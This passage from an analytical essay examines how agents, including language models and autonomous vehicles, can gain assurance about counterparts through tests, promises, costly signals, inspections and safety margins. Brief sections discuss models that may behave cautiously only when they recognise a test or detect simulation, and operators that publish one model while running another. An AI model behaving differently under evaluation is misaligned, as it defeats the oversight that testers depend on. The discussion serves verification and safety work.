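Language models act on written instructions, so a test measures a model and its prompt together. The original prompt in the collective-risk study mentioned twice that 2 units per round was an equal split. Without those two phrases, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units, and its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it. They contributed so much more than needed that their average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2. A different rewording, which kept all the rules and the equal-split phrases, cut Grok's contribution from 35.1 to 20.6 units.

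Changing the players' stated goal affected contributions more than changing the wording. When the researchers replaced words such as "disaster" and "climate account" with neutral ones, most models still contributed at zero risk. When they also told each player that only its own cash mattered, Claude's zero-risk contribution fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, but both still contributed about 20 at a risk of 10%. Under these instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna behaved roughly as the threshold suggests, contributing 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

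If a model's restraint survives such changes, the tester has better reason to treat it as a disposition of the model. Otherwise, the result applies only to the tested prompt. This matters a great deal when the counterpart belongs to someone else, because its operator writes the instructions and may keep them private. In the predator experiment by Okada and colleagues, a written description of the agent's attitude to risk accounted for the entire difference between the agent being attacked in 15% of solo trials and in 58%.

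### Repeat the tests for each new version

A good result for one version of a model is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. Affonso tested 25 models and found that cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. However, the three Granite models show that a tester can't predict how a middle-sized version will behave from the smaller and larger ones.

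Each test needs to be run enough times. Mammadli and colleagues estimate that comparisons between models in single-round games become stable at about 150 runs per pairing. Huynh and colleagues used ten games per condition, which is enough to show that Qwen nearly always skips the last payment, but not that another model never does. A model that makes the last payment in all ten games could still have a rate of skipping it of up to about 26%. Repeated runs are needed even when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Ten games at that setting still contained 5.5 different sequences of moves on average.

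### Asking the agent instead of watching it

Asking a model what it would do, or whether it understands the risk, is quicker than observing what it does, but a correct answer about the payoffs doesn't show that the model will act on it. In separate exchanges that had no effect on the game, Huynh and colleagues asked models whether a player earns more on average by contributing 2 in every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. At a risk of 10%, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna correctly chose contributing nothing in 97% of their answers during the first half of the game. The players who gave these answers still contributed 20.1 units on average, and at a risk of 90% they contributed 20.3.

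A model may also fail to use what it has worked out about its opponent. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three models whose internal workings can be inspected. In one game, the opponent picked between two actions with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it chose its move.

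The best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games, counting gains of any size. Llama 3.1 70B missed a substantial gain. Its play covered only 34% of the distance between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while the best reply to the probe's estimate would have covered nearly all of it. Adding the estimate to the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

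Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' stated estimates were less accurate than the probe's in four of five tasks, so asking a counterpart what it expects of you may not accurately reveal the information it holds. The models also responded less and less to new evidence as a game went on, so an agent's restraint may do less to repair its reputation late in a game than it would have at the start.

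The link between belief and action can be stronger in a model that reasons in writing first. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and colleagues (2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter model of this kind through 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against five fixed strategies. Its view of the opponent generally settled before its choice of action did, and its choice was usually better when that view was correct.

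One of the opponents played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move. After a series of mutual defections, the model increasingly mistook it for an opponent that always defects. This wrong belief led the model to keep defecting against a partner that would have cooperated again if the model had. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. To find out whether a counterpart can recover from an early misunderstanding, a tester has to create one and watch what happens next.

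### Tests that the agent recognises

A model that can tell a test from real use might act cautiously only in the test. The problem is the same as with a reckless agent that imitates a cautious one while the stakes are small, except that the model responds to signs of testing instead of the size of the stakes. It could do this without any plan, because training could have taught it one habit for problems that look like textbook exercises and another for ordinary work.

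The collective-risk game is easy to recognise because the original prompt describes it as a "group experiment that simulates a collective-risk social dilemma". The neutral prompt left out the dilemma's name, and at risks of 10% and 90% the average contributions of every model except Grok changed by half a unit or less. This is mildly reassuring, but the neutral prompt still mentioned a group experiment. The prompt that stressed the player's own cash opened with a reference to a "paid economics experiment", which may explain some of the large effect attributed to the stated goal.

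Sobotka and colleagues disguised their games more thoroughly. They presented the two-action game as a financial decision and a game about a hidden impostor as a search for a corporate spy. Their main findings about the models' internal estimates still held, which makes it less likely that those findings depend on a textbook format. This doesn't establish that a model would show the same restraint in a disguised game, and none of these experiments compares a model's behavior in a test with how it behaves in real use.

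A more direct check is to give the model the same decision in an obvious test and in an ordinary task, with the same information and payoffs. If the model holds back less often in the ordinary task, the tester should base p on that lower rate. If there is no difference, the model may still have noticed a clue, missed by the tester, that the ordinary task was also a test.

### What a passed test entitles one to assume

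If a counterpart holds back in all of 300 independent trials that cover the relevant stakes, partners and prompts, the agent can assume that this version of the counterpart fails to hold back in no more than about 1% of such situations. How far the agent can rely on this estimate in real use depends on how likely the results are to carry over.

For example, the agent might think there is a 5% chance that they don't carry over, and that the counterpart would then press half the time. If the counterpart otherwise presses 1% of the time, p is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.966. This is well above the critical belief of 0.75 in the game between the two neighbouring states, so a state with this evidence should hold back. At the one-lane bridge, the driver should drive on if a collision has a payoff of −10, because p then has to be above 0.9. If the payoff is −100, the driver should stop,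 because p has to be above 0.99.

More trials of the same kind would hardly help this driver. Even a million clean trials would raise p only to 0.975, because the driver would still have a 5% doubt about whether the test resembles the bridge. To get above 0.99, the driver would have to reduce that doubt to less than 2%, or find a reason, independent of the test, to expect restraint.

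## Obtaining assurances from a counterpart

A driver who needs p to be above 0.99, but whose tests support only 0.966, can ask the other driver for an assurance. The other driver might promise over the radio to stop, give up something a reckless driver would keep, fit a device that brakes his lorry automatically, or let an inspector check what he does at bridges. How much any of these should raise p depends on how easily a reckless driver could do the same. If reckless and cautious drivers are equally likely to give an assurance, the listener learns nothing from it about which kind he is facing.

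### Promises

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that cheap talk can be worthless even between two players who would both prefer mutual restraint. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out his example, in which the payoffs are R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, so the critical belief is 7/8. A player who plans to press gets 8 if the counterpart holds back and 7 if it presses, and therefore wants the counterpart to expect restraint. A player who plans to hold back wants the same, so players will promise to hold back whatever they intend.

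The argument requires T to be greater than P. In the game between the two neighbouring states, T and P are both 3, so a state that plans to mobilise gains nothing by lying about it. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested whether this matters. They had 160 people in Manchester play one of two similar assurance games for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do.

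| | T equal to P | T greater than P |
|---|---|---|
| Both held back, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both held back, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Only one held back, without messages | 30% | 27% |
| Only one held back, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Promises to hold back that players kept | 87% | 45% |

The results mostly support Aumann. Where players could gain from a false promise, they broke more than half of their promises, and messages made it more common for one player to hold back while the other pressed.

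Charness got much better results from games with T greater than P. Students in Barcelona played in pairs, and one player in each pair wrote a note saying what he or she intended to do. Both players held back in 86% of these games, compared with 16% when nobody could write. Writers kept 94% of their promises to hold back. That rate was above the critical beliefs in these games, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.875, so readers were right to rely on the notes.

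The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that it might matter whether writers chose their move before or after writing the note. A writer who has yet to choose can reason that the reader will probably believe the note, which makes holding back the writer's own best choice, while one who has already chosen to press can only use the note to mislead. When Charness made writers choose first, and told readers so, both players held back in only 38% of games. Writers kept 57% of their promises, well below the critical belief of about 0.86, so relying on a promise left readers worse off on average.

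Charness also tried the payoffs that Clark and colleagues had used in Manchester. In his experiment 84% of pairs held back, compared with 18.5% in theirs, so the payoffs can't explain the gap. His players wrote on paper and only one of each pair sent a message, while the Manchester players typed their announcements at the same time, but he couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

All these players preferred mutual restraint to exploiting a partner. Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which pressing always pays more. Writers promised to hold back in 71 of 90 games and kept the promise in 7. Readers were rarely fooled and held back after only 6 of the 71 promises, but they knew which game they were playing. An agent that doesn't know its counterpart's payoffs has less information. Suppose 20% of counterparts have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and the rest have assurance-game payoffs,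 and each kind promises as often as Charness's writers did in that game (79% and 95%, respectively). A promise then lowers the chance that the counterpart has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs only from 20% to about 17%.

Promises can therefore help two cautious agents who each fear that the other will lose its nerve, but they do little to expose an agent that wants to press. Past behaviour may be a better guide. In Feltovich's version of the Trust Game, messages from the second player to the first had little effect, but cooperation rose substantially when the first player could see what the second had done in an earlier game.

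### Language models with corrupted messages

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied what happens when messages between language models are tampered with. They tested seven models, each playing a Stag Hunt in groups made up of its own copies. The agents chose in turn, and each could read the earlier agents' choices and reasons. An agent that hunted the stag scored 4 if enough agents joined in and 0 otherwise, while one that hunted a hare always scored 2. The researchers secretly picked some agents as "corrupted" and reversed their choices. Each reversed choice went into the public record with a newly written reason and counted towards the result.

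In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one corrupted agent and 12% of the time with four. Most of this drop comes directly from the experiment reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose the stag and four of those choices are reversed, only one hunter is left. If the agents' original choices had counted, the groups with four corrupted agents would have succeeded 78% of the time.

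More worryingly, the other agents went on hunting the stag for a long time, although hunting hares would have guaranteed them 2. The uncorrupted agents earned 1.70 on average with three corrupted agents in the group, and 1.44 with four. The record did affect their choices, since an agent that saw only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than one that saw only hare reports. But their prompt included an instruction to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may have kept them hunting the stag when the record gave them reason to stop.

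The experiment is closer to a test of unreliable partners, and it doesn't show how language models respond to lies. The researchers reversed the action along with the report, so every report in the record matched the choice that counted, and an agent was right to believe it. Testing false promises would require falsifying the report and leaving the action unchanged, which Liu and colleagues propose for future work.

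### Concessions that a reckless agent would not make

A state that wants its neighbour to believe it is peaceful can make a concession first, such as withdrawing some troops. This is a costly signal if a peaceful state can bear the loss but an aggressive one would lose too much by imitating it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

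Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of Kydd's model with the following payoffs.

| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A trustworthy state has the payoffs of an assurance game, and an untrustworthy state has those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state knows its own type and thinks there is a probability t that the other is trustworthy. In the first round, the two states choose at the same time. The payoffs in this round are those in the table multiplied by α, which can be less than or greater than 1. Each state then sees what the other did, and they play again for the full payoffs.

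If t is 0.2, a trustworthy state would press in a single round, because t is below its critical belief of 0.5. Now suppose the states first play a round at half stakes (α = 0.5), in which each expects trustworthy states to hold back and untrustworthy ones to press. A state that sees the other hold back will then trust it in the second round. These expectations hold only if neither type gains by acting like the other.

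1. A trustworthy state that holds back has a 20% chance of meeting another like it, which brings 1 now and 2 later. Otherwise it loses 0.5 now and gets nothing later. The average is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.
2. If it presses instead, it has a 20% chance of getting 0.5 now. The other state then distrusts it, so it gets nothing later, and the average is 0.1.
3. An untrustworthy state that presses has a 20% chance of getting 1 now, and gets nothing later. The average is 0.2.
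4. If it imitates a trustworthy state, it has a 20% chance of getting 0.5 now and 2 later, when it betrays the state it has fooled. Otherwise it loses 0.5. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Each type does better by acting as the other state expects, so a concession identifies a trustworthy state with certainty. The same comparison for other values shows that, when t is below one half, only trustworthy states make the concession if

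2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

For t = 0.2, α must lie between 0.4 and about 0.67. If α is 0.2, an untrustworthy state gets 0.28 by imitating and 0.08 by pressing, so it imitates. If α is 1, a trustworthy state gets 0 by holding back and 0.2 by pressing, so it won't risk holding back.

A suitable α exists for any t above zero, which is Kydd's answer to theorists who think that distrustful states can never reassure each other. But the range of suitable values gets very narrow as trust falls. At t = 0.05, α must lie between 0.10 and 0.11, and two states that estimate t even slightly differently could easily miss that range.

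Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play the game for money. As the theory predicts, a concession was better evidence of trustworthiness when more was at stake. Players with trustworthy payoffs made fewer than 60% of the concessions when stakes were low (α = 0.2) but nearly 85% when they were high (α = 2). Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But when players began with a one-in-three chance of a trustworthy partner, 60–80% of trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes. Real players evidently need more initial trust than the model predicts.

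The untrustworthy states in the model are greedy but judge the danger correctly, which a reckless state may not do. In the example, an untrustworthy state expects less from imitating a trustworthy one than from pressing, partly because it might meet another untrustworthy state and lose 0.5. If it underestimates that loss by 30%, it values imitation at 0.22 instead of 0.1. That is more than the 0.2 it expects from pressing, so it makes the concession. Accepting danger is therefore a poor signal of caution, because an agent that doesn't mind danger will readily accept it. Scrapping bombers is a better signal, because the state gives up the means of attack that an aggressive neighbour would want to keep.

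How the receiver responds also affects how much a signal reveals. According to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that rewards every cooperative act gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate for the time being, so it learns less about which states are hostile. A less generous state learns more but gets less cooperation in the meantime. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) presents a model in which imitation never quite disappears. When reassurance is moderately costly, normal states sometimes offer it after a private warning sign, and bad states imitate them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided.

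### Commitments that depend on the other side

A state can also make itself unable to attack, for example by destroying the only bridges across the border. In the assurance game, a neighbour who sees this can be certain that the state will hold back (p = 1), and its best reply is to hold back as well. In Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, the neighbour's best reply is to press. In those two games, a commitment to hold back is safe only if it depends on what the other side does.

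Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Every dollar spent on fighting climate change is worth 2 units to each fund, and every dollar a fund spends on cleaning its own town's streets is worth 3 units to that fund alone. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both fight climate change and 30,000 if both clean their streets. If only one fights climate change, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both clean their streets. They would do better if each could commit to fighting climate change on condition that the other does too.

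Software could make such a commitment by reading the other side's software. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them, with payoffs R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program can read the other before it chooses. Both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, press.*

Alice and Bob play only once, but their programs match, so both programs hold back and each player gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program presses and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. A reckless player can't fake the assurance by submitting a copy, because the copy will hold back.

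This program recognises only exact copies of itself. If Bob's version contains one extra space, both programs press. Two funds with different purposes would almost certainly have different code. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore describe a more tolerant program, which holds back 1% of the time without looking at the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

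If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of stopping with a decision to hold back, so the simulation runs about 100 levels deep on average. Every level above then copies that decision, and both programs hold back. Against a program that always presses, the tolerant program presses 99% of the time, which leaves the aggressor with an average payoff of 1.03 instead of 3. The tolerant program can also cooperate with programs written quite differently, as long as they hold back when simulated.

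When one large commitment is too risky, two sides can sometimes disarm in stages. Each verifiably removes one of its options, then waits for the other to do the same. Software agents could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain choices. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the order of the steps must never give either side a reason to stop halfway, and that some games have no such order.

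### What goes wrong in Chicken

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the exact-copy program loses nothing by refusing to cooperate, because defecting is its best reply anyway. In Chicken, it crashes if the other driver also drives on, so two lorries whose exact-copy programs differ by one space will collide, and each driver gets −10 instead of 0. The tolerant program also crashes 99% of the time when it meets a program that always drives on, because it copies that behaviour.

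A program could avoid the crash by stopping whenever the other won't. *Modal Chicken*, a forum post that tries out several programs for this game, describes a program of this kind called CarefulBot and another called NerveBot, which never gives way and doesn't have to read the other program's code. CarefulBot reads NerveBot's code, finds that it will drive on, and stops. The post presents some of its proofs as uncertain, but this result follows directly from how the two programs work.

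When programs playing Chicken can read each other's code, the more reckless one can benefit, which gives designers another reason to enter a commitment race.

### Published code and real behaviour

Program equilibrium assumes that each side can predict the other's actions from its code, and that the published code makes the decision. Neither assumption is safe with current AI models.

The code that runs a language model reveals little about how the model will behave. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet work out a policy by reading them, as one can with the program above. Someone who has the weights can run the model, but learns only what it does in the situations they try. Publishing the weights therefore makes testing easier, but testing is still necessary. Even when the weights are public, the operator's private instructions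 can change how the model behaves.

A reckless operator can cheat even more simply by publishing a cautious model and running another one. A digital fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but not which file was running when a lorry reached the bridge. To find that out, somebody has to examine the machine or trust hardware that reports what it is running. Even if the published model is the one running, it could hold back only when it detects that another program is simulating it, just as a model might behave well only in tests.

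These checks take time and money. Perret and colleagues note that verifying what an AI agent does may require simulating its code, and that the resources this takes depend partly on how powerful the simulating agent is. A check also covers only the moment when it is made, so an agent that relies on checks has to decide how often to repeat them.

### How often to check

Suppose the two neighbouring states have agreed to keep their troops in barracks, and the payoffs of their game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 3, S = 0) now apply to each day. The first state can send an inspector on any day, which reduces its payoff by k = 2. Each day, the neighbour begins to mobilise in secret with probability b = 0.001. From then on, the first state gets 0 a day instead of 4, a loss of L = 4. An inspector who visits during a secret mobilisation discovers it with probability d = 0.8, and the troops then return to barracks.

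If the state inspects on a randomly chosen share q of days, a secret mobilisation lasts 1/(qd) days on average. As long as mobilisations are rare, inspections and losses together cost about

kq + bL/(qd)

per day. More frequent inspections raise the first term and lower the second, and the total is smallest when

q = √(bL / (kd)).

Here q is 0.05, so the state should inspect on one day in 20. The table shows how often it should inspect when one of the numbers changes.

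| Change | Share of days with an inspection | Average length of a secret mobilisation | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25 days | 0.2 |
| An inspection costs 8 instead of 2 | 2.5% | 50 days | 0.4 |
| An inspector detects 20% instead of 80% | 10% | 50 days | 0.4 |
| Secret mobilisation is four times as likely | 10% | 12.5 days | 0.4 |

With the original numbers, peace with inspections is worth 3.8 a day, compared with 3 for mobilising. If secret mobilisations began more often than about once in 40 days, peace would be worth less than mobilising even at the best rate of inspection, so the state should mobilise.

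The inspections need to be random because a neighbour that knew the schedule could mobilise after one visit and stand down before the next.

This calculation treats b as fixed, which suits a neighbour that breaks the agreement by mistake or on impulse. Inspections can also deter a neighbour that weighs the consequences. If it gains g for each day of secret mobilisation and loses f when an inspector discovers it, it expects to gain g/(qd) − f. Mobilising is then unprofitable if

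q > g / (df).

If g is 1 and f is 10, the state has to inspect on more than 12.5% of days, even though 5% would be enough to limit its losses from an impulsive neighbour. If f is also 1, even daily inspections won't deter the neighbour, because it would still gain 1.25 on average from each secret mobilisation and lose only 1 on discovery. The state would need harsher penalties or better inspectors.

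When deterrence works, the inspectors never find anything, so the state is tempted to stop paying for them, and the neighbour may expect it to do so. The state can avoid this problem by committing to the inspections in advance, for instance by giving an independent agency a budget reserved for them.

How often to check also depends on how long the relationship will last. Perret and colleagues model agents that check every round until a partner has cooperated often enough. These agents then cooperate unconditionally and check only occasionally, unless they catch a betrayal. One rival strategy cooperates just long enough to earn this trust and then betrays it. In many of the games, agents that relaxed their checks still did better than agents that checked every round. The effect on cooperation was smallest in the Stag Hunt.

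Suppose an agent and its counterpart each get 1 point per round for mutual restraint. Betrayal earns the counterpart 1.5 points per round, but once caught, it gets nothing in later rounds. If the agent checks 10% of the time, a counterpart that starts betraying it with 47 rounds left can expect about 15 points in total, compared with 47 for continued restraint. With nine rounds left, it can expect about 9.2 points from betrayal and 9 from restraint. If the counterpart knows when the relationship will end, the agent should therefore check more often as the end approaches.

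## Limiting the loss if the assumption is wrong

A driver on a main road relies on the driver in front not to stop suddenly. She can't test him or inspect his brakes, but she can decide how far behind him to stay. A longer gap takes up more road space but protects her if she has misjudged him.

### The price of an assumption

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated how long the gap must be. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they call their rules for automated cars Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). When one car follows another, the smallest safe gap is

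vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2m).

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, accelerates at no more than a while reacting, and then brakes at b or harder. The hardest braking it expects from the front car is m. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

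Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² while reacting, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m before braking and 55.1 m while braking, or 65.4 m in all. A front car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m, so the gap must be 40.4 m. The table shows the gap for other values of m, and how many cars an hour one lane can carry if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly that gap.

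| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

If drivers expect the car in front to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 8, 22% more cars can use the lane. But if the front car then brakes at 8, the rear car may hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). The rear car would avoid the crash if it braked at 4.8 m/s² instead of the 4 it had assumed for itself, so a cautious estimate of one's own abilities can partly make up for a mistake about the counterpart.

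RSS also requires a "proper response" once the gap becomes too short. After its reaction time, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than m and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem-proving program to confirm that the RSS model is safe and optimal in the direction of travel.

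The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that RSS does not cover the opposite case. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero at 20 m/s. But the rear car is still speeding up when the front car starts to slow down, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 m.

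### Which assumptions are reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose values such as m, because no driver can know exactly how hard the car in front can brake. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has taken a step in that direction with its standard 2846. IEEE's overview of the draft (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

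The standard lists the behaviours that developers must set a limit on in each situation. For a car following another, the list contains only how hard the car in front may brake. For a car passing a cyclist, it includes how fast the cyclist may move sideways. At a junction where a parked lorry blocks the view, it covers people who may be hidden.

The numbers have to be chosen separately, and IEEE found only two precedents in regulation at the time. A German rule allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 45.4 m in the table. A United Nations rule treated any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that figure applied to the automated car's own braking, so it is little help in deciding what to expect from others.

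IEEE's working group published the standard in April 2022 and has since completed an amendment, 2846a-2025. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it doesn't guarantee safety. A car may assume a reasonable maximum for a cyclist's sideways speed and still fail to detect the cyclist.

### A robot that allows for everything

IEEE's overview cites measurements of how fast people cross at junctions. The averages are between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, but one source gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters. Suppose a delivery robot needs two seconds to pass a woman standing 5 m from its path. If it assumes a top speed of 1.9 m/s, she could cover 3.8 m in that time, so it can go. If it assumes 12.4 m/s, she could cover 24.8 m, so it has to wait. In a busy station there is always somebody within 25 m, so a robot that assumes the higher speed would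 never move.

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, after 2010 work by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause. They argued that better predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve it, because a dense crowd may leave no gap wide enough for a robot even if every prediction is right. People get through crowds by making room for one another, so a robot has to expect people to make some room for it too.

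A robot that relies on people to make room may meet someone who doesn't, such as a man looking at his phone. It can still set off if it has a safe fallback, an action whose worst outcome is tolerable whatever the counterpart does. For a slow robot that can stop within a few centimetres, stopping is usually such an action. A car on a motorway has no equivalent, since stopping there can cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly point out that a car with others on all sides can't rule out a collision whatever it does, and that it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

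Mobileye also argues that the public won't accept "super-conservative" automated vehicles. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a car that blocks traffic or brakes for no visible reason also creates risks for others.

### Trusting a prediction less when it fails

In 2018 Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a planner that lets a robot adjust its caution to each person by tracking how well its model predicts that person's movements. The robot plans around a narrow range of paths the person might take while the predictions hold, and widens that range when they fail.

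For example, a robot might predict that a woman is walking to a door. If the model is good, she steps towards the door 90% of the time and in each of the three other directions 3.3% of the time. If the model is poor, all four directions are equally likely. The robot starts 80% confident that the model is good. If she steps sideways once, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 35%, and a second sidestep lowers it to 7%. The robot's path is on her left, and the chance that she steps into it next has risen from 8% to 24%, so the robot should leave more room.

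The robot doesn't need to know why she stepped aside. She may be avoiding a puddle that its sensors can't detect. If she then takes three steps towards the door, its confidence returns to 77%, and it can pass closer again.

This method can't protect the robot the first time a prediction fails, because it adds distance only afterwards. It also does little against a counterpart that deliberately behaves as predicted until the stakes are high. The robot still needs a minimum distance that it keeps however confident it is in its predictions.

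Current guidance for automated cars includes the same general idea. A recommended practice that accompanies IEEE standard 2846 covers how to choose values for the assumptions and update them as a situation develops (IEEE, 2024).

### Betting part of the stake

Sometimes an agent has a belief about its counterpart that would be profitable to act on if true, and a safe strategy that ignores the belief. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies how far to trust the belief. Its first example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't.

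An agent that picks heads or tails at random averages 0 whatever the other player does. If it believes that the other player always shows heads, it can always show heads too, which wins 1 every time if the belief is right and loses 1 every time if the other player always shows tails. It can also act on the belief with probability λ and pick at random the rest of the time. It then averages λ if the belief is right and −λ if it is completely wrong.

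The best possible payoff is 1 whether the belief is right or wrong, so the agent falls short of it by 1 − λ if the belief is right and by 1 + λ if it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy has a better trade-off, since any strategy that falls at most 1 − λ short when the belief is right must fall at least 1 + λ short when it is as wrong as possible.

In other games, the possible loss also depends on how differently the counterpart's possible types behave, so even a wrong belief causes little loss if they all behave almost alike. An agent that fully trusts its belief falls short by at most μη, where μ is the largest average payoff the agent can face, counting losses as positive, and η ranges from 0 for identical types to 2 for types that never choose the same action.

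The same method applies to the game between the two neighbouring states (R = 4, T = 3, P = 3, S = 0), where mobilising is the safe strategy. A state that holds back with probability λ averages 3 + λ against a peaceful neighbour and 3 − 3λ against one that mobilises, or 3.2 and 2.4 when λ is 0.2.

But a state that draws lots still gets 0 if it holds back on the wrong day. If it can send home a fifth of its troops instead, and the payoffs change in proportion, it is sure to get either 3.2 or 2.4, depending on what the other state does. When a single bad outcome would be ruinous, dividing the stake is safer than randomising.

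A state that is sure of its estimate of p and cares only about its average payoff has no reason to compromise. Its average payoff is 3 + λ(4p − 3), so it does best with the highest possible λ if p is above the critical belief of 3/4, and with the lowest if p is below it. A compromise makes sense for a state that doubts its estimate of p or couldn't withstand the worst case.

### Risking only what cooperation has earned

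The choice of λ can also depend on how much the state has already gained from the relationship. Suppose the game repeats daily, and the first state allows itself to end up at most 3 points worse off than if it had mobilised every day. It can hold back on the first day. If the neighbour mobilises, the state gets 0 instead of 3, has used up its allowance, and mobilises from then on. Each peaceful day gives it 4 instead of 3 and adds 1 to the allowance. After three peaceful days the allowance is 6, enough to cover the losses from two betrayals.

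Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) call this allowance risk capital in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*. Their program at first treats the counterpart as hostile. As the program's earnings rise above what it could have guaranteed itself, it gives more weight to the possibility that the counterpart will cooperate in return. They trained agents to play 100 rounds of a Stag Hunt in which always pressing guarantees 25 points and full cooperation brings 100. The table shows the average scores.

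| | Against a copy of itself | Against a hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning program | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Risk capital, starting at 0 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| Risk capital, starting at 1 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

The ordinary program does best with a copy of itself and loses almost everything to a hostile opponent. Two agents that start with no risk capital hardly cooperate, because while both press, neither earns more than the guaranteed amount, so neither has anything to risk. A starting allowance of 1 point, the largest difference between two payoffs in a single round, raises the score against a copy from 27 to 73 and lowers the score against the hostile opponent by only about a quarter of a point.

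Even a very small allowance can grow quickly. In a simplified version of the model where the agent gains as much from a counterpart's returned cooperation as it loses from a betrayal, the probability with which it can risk cooperating grows by up to 62% a round. An agent that starts at 1% could reach full cooperation after about ten rounds at the earliest.

An agent can start small to find out whether a partner is honest. Risk capital limits the agent's average loss even if it never finds out. But if the stakes suddenly rise, the agent can lose more in one betrayal than it earned in all the earlier rounds. Roman and colleagues also warn that an exploitative partner can leave the agent with slightly more than its guaranteed payoff and keep the rest. They add that the guaranteed payoff may be hard to calculate in complicated settings.

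### Treating uncertainty as a cost

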